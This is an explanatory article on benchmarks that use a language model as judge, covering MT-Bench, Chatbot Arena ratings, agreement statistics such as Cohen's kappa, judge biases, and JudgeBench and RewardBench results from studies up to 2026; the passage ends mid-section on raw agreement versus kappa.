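# Benchmarks with a language model as judge: agreement with human raters, contamination, and what the scores show

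## How a benchmark with a model as judge works

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to several AI models in order to compare them. Many are ground-truth benchmarks, which are scored with an answer key, as for multiple-choice questions, or by running a program to see whether it passes its tests. A language model is a system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that takes in text and produces text. Much of what people ask of it, such as a letter to a landlord or a summary of a report, has no single correct answer. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a second language model, called the judge, to grade such answers. A judged benchmark is a fixed set of prompts whose answers are scored by a judge.

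The best-known older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. Suppose a model is asked to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty, and the reference is "Rivers carry dissolved salt from rocks to the sea." The correct answer "Rain wears minerals out of stone, and streams wash them into the ocean" shares only the word "the" with the reference, while the wrong answer "Rivers carry dissolved salt from the sea to rocks" shares every word. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of model judges, considered such measures ineffective for open-ended questions. They called human rating the gold standard, but very slow and expensive. Model judges are cheap by comparison. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*,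 paid about $157 for some 60,000 verdicts from five models.

The use of language models as judges has grown quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model as judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 43% used human raters and only 16% checked the judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a similar pattern in research on uncertainty in generated text. Of 67 papers, 61 used an automated method, most often a language model, to decide correctness, and 14 of those 61 validated the method against human judgement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 used OpenAI's GPT models as judges, and 27 of those used no other model family.

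### The parts of a judged benchmark

Every judged benchmark has prompts, answers from the models under test, a judge with its instructions, and a rule that turns verdicts into a score. In an invented benchmark of 100 prompts, a new model answers every prompt, and so does an older model that serves as the fixed baseline. For each prompt, the judge receives the request, the two answers without the models' names, and an instruction. The instruction can be very short. Han and Kim asked "Which response better serves the user's request?" and required a justification of at most three sentences, followed by a last line giving the verdict as A, B or tie. A program collects the last lines. If the new model wins 55 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 35, and a tie counts as half a win, its win rate against the baseline is 60%.

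That 60% depends on the rest of the setup as well as on the new model. A stronger baseline would lower it, and a set of prompts with more programming might too. The order of the answers also matters, because many judges have a position bias, meaning they tend to favour the first answer (or, less often, the second). Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They recorded conflicting verdicts as ties. Han and Kim followed the same rule three years later, and their five judges reached the same result in both orders in only 78.5% to 89.4% of cases. Randomising the order takes one call to the judge per pair instead of two, and the bias should roughly cancel over a large number of prompts.

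### Pairwise, single-answer and rubric grading

In a pairwise comparison, the form used in the example, the judge sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred, and each pair needs verdicts on many prompts. Comparing every model with the same baseline model takes only one comparison per model and prompt, but then two new models are compared only indirectly, through their results against the baseline.

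In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 10, instead of comparing two answers. The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models. Zheng and colleagues expected that a judge might miss small differences between answers it doesn't see side by side, and that absolute scores would shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. An average of 8.2 from one judge can't be compared directly with an average of 7.9 from another.

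The judge can also grade against a reference solution or a rubric (a written list of criteria) that a person or a model prepared beforehand. A rubric for the question about the sea might give three points for explaining that the salt comes from rocks, two for using only words that a ten-year-old knows, and one for keeping under 100 words. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets four points out of six. The judge then decides several narrow questions instead of one broad one, though the score also depends on how well the rubric's author chose the criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that evaluators in health care already use judges this way, with criteria written by experts.

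A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise accept a confident mistake. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as a judge on ten mathematics questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution, it failed in only 3 of 20. GPT-4 had written that solution itself before seeing the answers it was judging, so it could often solve a problem and still misjudge someone else's attempt.

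### Chatbot Arena and its ratings

Researchers need many human verdicts to find out whether a judge can stand in for people, and they usually get them from Chatbot Arena, a public website later called LMArena and now Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The founders chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading scale. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from users who already know the models' names do not affect the ranking. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million in June 2026.

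A plain win rate over all these votes would be unfair, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead gives each model a rating by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons from 1952. If d is model A's rating minus model B's, then

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should win about 64% of their comparisons, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would not change them. The scale comes from chess, where the US federation had already set 200 points as the width of a class of players, according to *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a University at Buffalo course page on chess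 data.

The formula also predicts results between models that were never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most language models don't change between releases. Arena found that fitting all votes at once, with a tie counted as half a win and half a loss, gave steadier ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty. The same method can also remove the effect of length and formatting from the ratings, an adjustment called style control.

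Arena's votes record which answers users liked. A visitor who asks about tax law may well vote for a wrong answer if it is clear and friendly. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference (Arena, 2026). A judge that agrees closely with Arena votes therefore matches the preferences of Arena's users, which may or may not be what a benchmark's makers want to measure.

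Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's prompts, near copies of them, or other information that raises the model's score without raising its ability. Chiang and colleagues saw it as an ongoing risk for any fixed set of questions, and as one reason to collect new ones from users.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It depends heavily on whether ties are included. Two raters who pick at random agree a third of the time if the options are A, B or tie, and half the time if ties are left out. Zheng and colleagues left ties out when they found that GPT-4 agrees with people in over 80% of cases, the best-known figure in the field.

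Raw agreement can also be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a strong model plays a weak one and people prefer the strong model's answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. A judge that always names the strong model, without reading anything, agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall shares of verdicts but assigned them blindly. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only that often and 1 when they always agree. For the judge that always names the strong model, chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0. A judge that reads the answers might name the strong model 80 times, as people do, and agree with them on 70 of the 100 comparisons. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2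 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. If the judge and the people had each split their verdicts evenly between the two models, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.4.

The Spearman rank correlation is the usual measure for comparing whole rankings. It is 1 for two identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. For n models without tied ranks, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If a judge ranks five models as people do but swaps the first two, S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Swapping the last two instead also gives 0.9, even though the judge then gets the winner right.

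### Why a judge can be wrong about answers and right about models

Kappa and raw agreement usually describe item-level agreement, which is how often judge and human give the same verdict on the same answers. Rank correlation describes ranking-level agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of models matches the human ranking. Either kind of agreement can be high while the other is low. In the following invented example, models X, Y and Z each answer 100 prompts and are judged against a common baseline, with no ties.

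| | People's verdicts | Judge 1: wrong on 30% of items, evenly spread | Judge 2: wrong on 15% of items, always in favour of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for X | 70 | 58 | 70 |
| Wins for Y | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wins for Z | 30 | 42 | 75 |
| Raw agreement with people | – | 70% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Spearman correlation | – | 1 | −0.5 |

Judge 1 turns 21 of X's 70 wins into losses and 9 of its 30 losses into wins, leaving X with 58 wins. The same error rate raises Z from 30 wins to 42. The win rates move closer to 50%, but their order stays the same. Judge 2 makes half as many mistakes and scores better on both item-level measures, yet it ranks the weakest model first. More prompts would not correct that ranking, because the same error would recur in every new batch. Judge 1 would benefit from more prompts because its errors shrink the gap between X and Y from 20 points to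 8. Showing that the gap is real therefore takes roughly six times as many prompts as it would with human verdicts.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyzes theoretically when a judge's scores rank models correctly. If answers are either good or bad, the scores are enough to recover the true order as long as the judge errs at the same rates whichever model wrote the answer and passes good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more grades, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a judge grades answers on a scale of 0 to 2. It gives a 2 to every answer that deserves a 1 or a 2, and a 0 to every other answer, whichever model wrote it. A model whose answers all deserve a 1 gets an average of 2. A model whose answers deserve a 2 on 60% of prompts and a 0 on the rest gets an average of 1.2. The judge ranks the second model lower, although its true average is 1.2 and the first model's is 1.

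Han and Kim measured both levels on real data. They took 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models, each with one user's vote, and had five judges decide them again. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had a kappa of only 0.27 with the voters but a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.20 and 0.78, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, had 0.05 and 0.22. The kappas probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because the sample contained no tied votes, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement, and because a single user's vote is a noisy guide to what most readers would prefer.

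The direction of the errors largely explains the gap between Haiku and Luna. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is 0, Luna scored Anthropic's models about 0.25 higher than the voters did, and the voters had ranked those models in the last three places. Haiku scored Anthropic's models 0.10 lower than the voters did and Google's 0.13 higher. But the voters had ranked Google's two models first and fourth, so Haiku's bias mostly widened the gaps between models and barely changed their order. With a different set of models, the same bias might have made Haiku's 0.97 much lower.

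Averaging a judge's ratings does not always bring them into close agreement with human ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated traits in the behaviour of 25 models. The correlation between their ratings of single text samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement greatly on most traits, but agreement on deference remained poor.

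A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the models differ widely, because the best are easy to tell from the worst. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, notes that practitioners more often need to separate a few strong systems, or two versions of one system, and leaves open whether judges are sensitive enough for that. Arena reported results for a related tool, a model it trained on its users' votes to predict new ones. For models released after the training data ended, the predicted ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live ones. The tool identified the better of two models in over 90% of cases when their ratings were more than 10 points apart, and in all cases when they were more than 15 points apart. Under the rating formula, a 10-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4%. When the difference was below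 5 points, even the live votes did not separate the models.

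## MT-Bench and the finding of 80 percent agreement

Zheng and colleagues based their figure of over 80% on votes from paid raters, who compared answers to MT-Bench, and from visitors to Chatbot Arena. The team wrote MT-Bench, a judged benchmark, for the study because scores on existing benchmarks were a poor guide to how well a model works as an assistant. LLaMA-13B, which had only learned to continue text, did respectably on multiple-choice tests, but people often disliked its answers to open-ended requests. They preferred answers from Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

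### Questions, models and raters

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns, a request and a follow-up that builds on it. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A mathematics question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that gets the first turn right already has the answer to the second.

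For the second turn, the judge reads both conversations in full. The team first tried putting the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the models' earlier answers. In one case, the user asked for a plan based on "your second example". GPT-4 used the second example from the wrong model's answer and marked down the model that had followed the instruction.

Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 were the leading commercial models of early 2023. The other three were LLaMA-13B and two chat models built on LLaMA, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. The models therefore varied widely in quality, which affects the agreement figures.

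The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities, and earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They saw two anonymous answers side by side, with nearly the same instructions as the model judge, and were asked to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. Together they cast about 3,000 votes. The team also drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena, which had been running for a month. These votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine models.

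### One judge, four numbers

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen human rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 66% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time. When the team excluded comparisons in which either judge had declared a tie, these figures rose to 85% and 81%.

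With chance agreement at 33% when ties count and 50% when they don't, the approximate kappas for GPT-4 and the raters are

with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.49

without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70

| First-turn questions | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Raw agreement, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Approximate kappa, ties counted | 0.49 | 0.45 |
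| Approximate kappa, ties left out | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The figures 66%, 85%, 0.49 and 0.70 all describe the same judge on the same questions and are easy to mix up. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 judges, gives a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench. The 85% excludes ties, but the 0.48 appears to include them.

Leaving out ties reduces the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater from 1,343 to 859, or 64% of the total. The excluded comparisons are mostly the hard cases, and they include every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, since the team counted those as ties. The 85% is therefore the agreement on cases where the rater had a preference and GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders.

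A judge with unstable verdicts can still score high on agreement without ties, because that measure leaves the unstable verdicts out. On the Arena votes, the team also tried GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look nearly equal. With ties, GPT-4 reached 64% and the others only 53% and 54%. The weaker judges gave a stable verdict much less often, so fewer of their comparisons were counted in the figures without ties (about half, against 63% for GPT-4), and those were presumably the easy ones. A version of Vicuna-13B that the team trained on 20,000 Arena votes shows the same pattern, with 85.5% agreement without ties and 56.8% with them.

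### Whether GPT-4 agrees with people as well as people do

The paper became famous for comparing GPT-4 with a second human rater, but the data only roughly support the comparison. The 81% agreement between two human raters is based on 479 comparisons, so its standard error is almost 2 percentage points, and GPT-4's 4-point lead could be partly luck. On second-turn questions with ties counted, human raters agreed slightly more often with each other (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

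The definition of agreement also favours the judge, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Similarly, if 80% of people prefer answer A on every question, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

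A judge that always gave the majority verdict would get the highest possible agreement with individual raters. On first-turn questions, individual raters agreed with the majority 81% of the time with ties included and 90% with ties excluded. GPT-4's agreement was 66% with ties, 15 points below the maximum, and 85% without ties, 5 points below. Both maximums are somewhat too high because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority and most comparisons had very few raters.

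Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated chance-corrected agreement from the published votes. They kept the 761 comparisons with at least two human ratings and used Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works with any number of raters. They counted a tie against a win as a milder disagreement than two opposite wins. Alpha was 0.478 among people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, whereas the approximate kappas in the table above put GPT-4 slightly ahead. Those kappas were calculated as if everyone chose A, B and tie equally often, while alpha uses the real shares. Haldar and Hockenmaier's result therefore deserves more weight, although it covers fewer comparisons. GPT-4 was probably a little worse than a second graduate student at predicting what a first one would prefer, and by either calculation the students did not agree with each other very well.

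Zheng and colleagues also tried to find out who was right when GPT-4 and a rater disagreed, by showing the rater GPT-4's verdict and explanation. Raters called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of them had no doubt overlooked something. But the team did not show anyone a well-written argument for the opposite verdict, so it is hard to know how many were willing to change their vote only because the explanation was persuasive.

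### Close and distant models

The 85% is an average over 15 pairs of models. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair, again without ties, it ranged from 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. One would expect this, since almost any judge can see that LLaMA-13B's answers are worse than GPT-4's. LLaMA-13B won between 2% and 15% of its comparisons, depending on the category.

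The average therefore depends on which models are in the study. In an invented example, a judge agrees with people on 73% of comparisons between close models and 97% of those between distant ones. The average is 85% if half the comparisons are of each kind, but 73% with the same judge if all of them are between close models. Agreement of 70% without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the average of 85%.

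GPT-4's verdicts were also less stable when the two models were similar in quality. When the order of the answers was reversed, it gave the same verdict in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 73.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B and 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

Lambert's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, gives a recent example of close models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and their headline benchmark scores differed too little to settle which one to use. When models are this close, the bottom of Zheng and colleagues' agreement range is a better guide than the average.

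### GPT-4.1 against users' votes in 2025

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied a newer judge and newer models. They used votes from Search Arena, a branch of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web before answering. They had GPT-4.1, a recent OpenAI model at the time, judge 5,103 comparisons between such systems.

Users picked a winner in 3,475 of these comparisons. GPT-4.1 picked the same answer in 2,298 of them and the other answer in 1,102, and it called about 75 a tie. It therefore agreed with users in 67.6% of the 3,400 cases where both picked a winner, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. The comparable figure for GPT-4 on Arena votes in 2023 was 87% agreement.

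Counting ties lowers agreement further. Users declared a tie or marked both answers as bad in 32% of the comparisons, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%, or about 217. In about 75 of those, the user had picked a winner, which leaves about 142 shared ties. With these included, the verdicts match in roughly 2,440 of 5,103 comparisons, or 48%, compared with 64% for GPT-4 in 2023.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report the 1,102 opposite verdicts, which they call inversions, and compare them with the 817 inversions of their own method. That method has a language model list the relevant facts for a question and prefers the answer that contains more of them. Ties don't count as inversions, so a method that declares more ties will tend to have fewer inversions. The fact-counting method declared a tie in about 800 of the comparisons that users had decided, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4.1.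 When both the method and the user named a winner, they agreed in 1,862 of 2,679 cases, or 69.5%. That rate is about 2 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's.

The fall from 87% to 67.6% fits the idea that judges do worse when models are similar in quality. Search Arena compared commercial systems such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, which are probably much closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were. But other things changed as well. Almost 40% of the questions were in languages other than English, and users may have been swayed by how a system presented its citations.

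The procedure also differed. GPT-4.1 judged each pair only once, in random order, so verdicts that would have changed with the order were counted instead of becoming ties. This could lower the measured agreement considerably. For example, if a judge has a stable verdict on two thirds of comparisons and agrees with users on 77% of those, while its other verdicts are no better than coin tosses, its agreement would be 77% when it judges each pair in both orders and ties are left out, but 68% when it judges each pair once. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show how much of the fall is due to more closely matched models.

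### The tests for bias

Zheng and colleagues tested their judges for several weaknesses. To measure position bias, they needed pairs of answers of about equal quality, so they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
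| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

In the remaining cases the judge gave no usable verdict. The test is hard by design, and even people would struggle to choose between some of these answers. The right verdict on such a pair is usually a tie, but GPT-4 often preferred the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's bias was toward the label "Assistant A" rather than the position, and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the team renamed the assistants.

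The share of consistent verdicts also varied by subject. It was 86% for mathematics and coding, but only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. A judge is most needed for the open-ended questions in writing and the humanities, since a program can often check answers in mathematics and coding.

Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with the raters stayed about the same. A judge can thus become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The longer prompt also cost four times as much, and the team kept the plain one.

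Haldar and Hockenmaier found another kind of instability by giving newer judges each MT-Bench comparison three times, with the answers in the same order and the usual randomness in the judges' output. The most stable of their three judges, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. It also agreed best with people, with an alpha of 0.426. On a different task, checking summaries for factual errors, the majority verdict from three runs agreed better with human labels than the verdict from a single run. Turning off the randomness made the judges repeatable but slightly less accurate.

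To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and placed the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers and GPT-4 on 2. The difference is clear, but with so few answers GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also covers only the crudest padding. Real long answers usually contain some extra information, and it is harder to say when a judge gives too much credit for it.

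In the mathematics test, GPT-4 failed as a judge in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 with one. It failed in 6 when it had to solve the problem itself before grading, within the same response. In some of those 6 trials, it copied a mistake from one of the answers into its own working.

One of the paper's examples shows how an answer being graded can mislead the judge. A customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One model gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 worked out the three amounts correctly, but wrote that they added up to $295 and judged the second model right. When asked the same question without the two answers, it gave the correct total of $280.

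The team also looked for self-preference, but had too little data to reach a conclusion.

### MT-Bench today

In June 2023, LMSYS, which then ran the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, added MT-Bench scores to it as a separate column (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). The scores came from single-answer grading, in which GPT-4 marked each of a model's 160 answers (two per question) out of 10 and the marks were averaged. Zheng and colleagues converted such marks into pairwise verdicts and checked them against the human raters' verdicts on the first-turn questions. When ties were left out, the converted marks agreed with the raters 85% of the time, the same rate as when GPT-4 compared two answers directly. Agreement was lower with ties counted, at 60% for the converted marks and 66% for direct comparison, partly because two answers often get the same mark.

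GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in the original paper and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, which left only about one point of the scale for better models. In April 2024, Arena tested how well MT-Bench could rank 20 leading models. Its ranking had 91.3% agreement with the ranking from users' votes, but its agreement was 22.6% on a stricter measure that accounts for uncertainty in the scores. Under this measure, a benchmark gains a point for each pair of models it confidently ranks in the same order as the votes, gains nothing for a pair it can't separate, and loses a point for a pair it confidently ranks in the wrong order. Most of MT-Bench's loss came from pairs it couldn't separate, because it had only 80 questions and the scores were crowded near the top, so the margins of error overlapped.

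Lambert lists MT-Bench among the standard tests of the "chat era" of 2022 and 2023, when developers were mainly teaching models to converse. He says every generation of benchmarks eventually saturates, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. Zheng and colleagues had also seen small models gain a lot on MT-Bench but little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was an early sign that a high MT-Bench score could mean less than it seemed to.

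Researchers now use MT-Bench mostly to test judges. The human votes are public, and a new judge's verdicts on the same pairs of answers are easy to collect. Norman and colleagues call MT-Bench the most widely used test of judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested methods for reducing bias in judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, and the best combination of model and method reached a kappa of 0.549.

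MT-Bench is also becoming outdated for this purpose. Its answers come from six models of early 2023, so many of the comparisons are easier than those a judge faces now. The questions and votes have been on the internet for three years, so newer judges may have seen them in training. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges all have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, even though some are far more capable than others. Disagreement among the original raters probably explains much of this narrow range. They agreed with each other (alpha of 0.478) no more than the better judges agreed with them, which leaves a more capable judge little room to score higher.

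## Twenty-one judges tested in 2026

The narrow range of kappas on MT-Bench could mean that the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' audit are about equally good, or that MT-Bench doesn't measure the differences between them. The audit also used JudgeBench and RewardBench, two other labelled sets that help distinguish between these explanations. In March and April 2026, the team collected about 541,000 judgments from models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Every judge received the same pairwise prompt at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and the team turned this off or limited it where it could.

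### Where the labels come from

The MT-Bench labels record which answers Zheng and colleagues' human raters preferred, while the JudgeBench labels record which answers are correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that on hard problems, people working under time pressure may prefer a plausible or long answer to a correct one. They therefore took questions from existing benchmarks whose answers can be checked: 154 from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice exam, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 mathematics problems and 42 programming tasks. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, answered each question several times. The team kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so both answers in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style.

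Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A judge scored only if it picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, about twice that, though Tan and colleagues describe the result as no better than guessing. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0, which probably explains how PandaLM, a model trained specifically for judging, could score as low as 13.1%.

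*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was made to test reward models, which give each answer a numerical score that developers use to train other models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The reason for the labels varies. In the programming pairs, the rejected code contains a bug, and for dangerous requests the chosen answer is a refusal. In some easy chat pairs, the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model. MT-Bench supplied 105 of the pairs, so the two sets overlap slightly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided some labels in the harder chat section. On those pairs, a high score means agreement with another model judge.

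Norman and colleagues used the original RewardBench, not its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5% overall but 41.9% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Some labels also come from language models, two of which had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate.

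Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 candidate answers on other benchmarks, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the scores. When they used 17 reward models to train a language model, the scores only helped to identify the poor ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave bad results because their base model differed from that of the language model being trained.

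### How the ranking depends on the labels

Norman and colleagues' kappas vary much more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The table lists eight of the judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
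| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |
| Range of all 21 | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranks 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Its 5th place means little, because the kappas of the judges ranked 5th to 16th are within 0.033 of each other and the sampling error of a single kappa is about 0.03 in either direction. The sampling error on JudgeBench is larger, about 0.1, because there are only 350 pairs, but Llama's kappa of 0.283 is still far below the best.

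Successive OpenAI models show the same contrast. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. The judges therefore differ in their ability to recognise correct answers, but this difference barely shows in their MT-Bench scores. They may still be about equally good at predicting which answer a graduate student will prefer.

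JudgeBench largely measures whether a judge can solve the problems itself. Tan and colleagues gave four models the questions without the answers, and three of them solved about the same share of questions as they had judged answer pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The two rates differed more within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming tasks but judged only 64.3% of those pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of those pairs correctly.

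Turning off reasoning matters a great deal on JudgeBench. In Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% when set to reason briefly and 80.9% when set to reason at length. GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.606, measured without reasoning, probably understates what it can do. The reasoning setting differed between judges. Norman and colleagues' configuration table lists no restriction on reasoning for MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese reasoning model, which may be why it rises from 17th place on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench.

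### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

The audit's main claim is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges perform. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has raw agreement of 84.8% and a kappa of 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that level, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.48 they quote.

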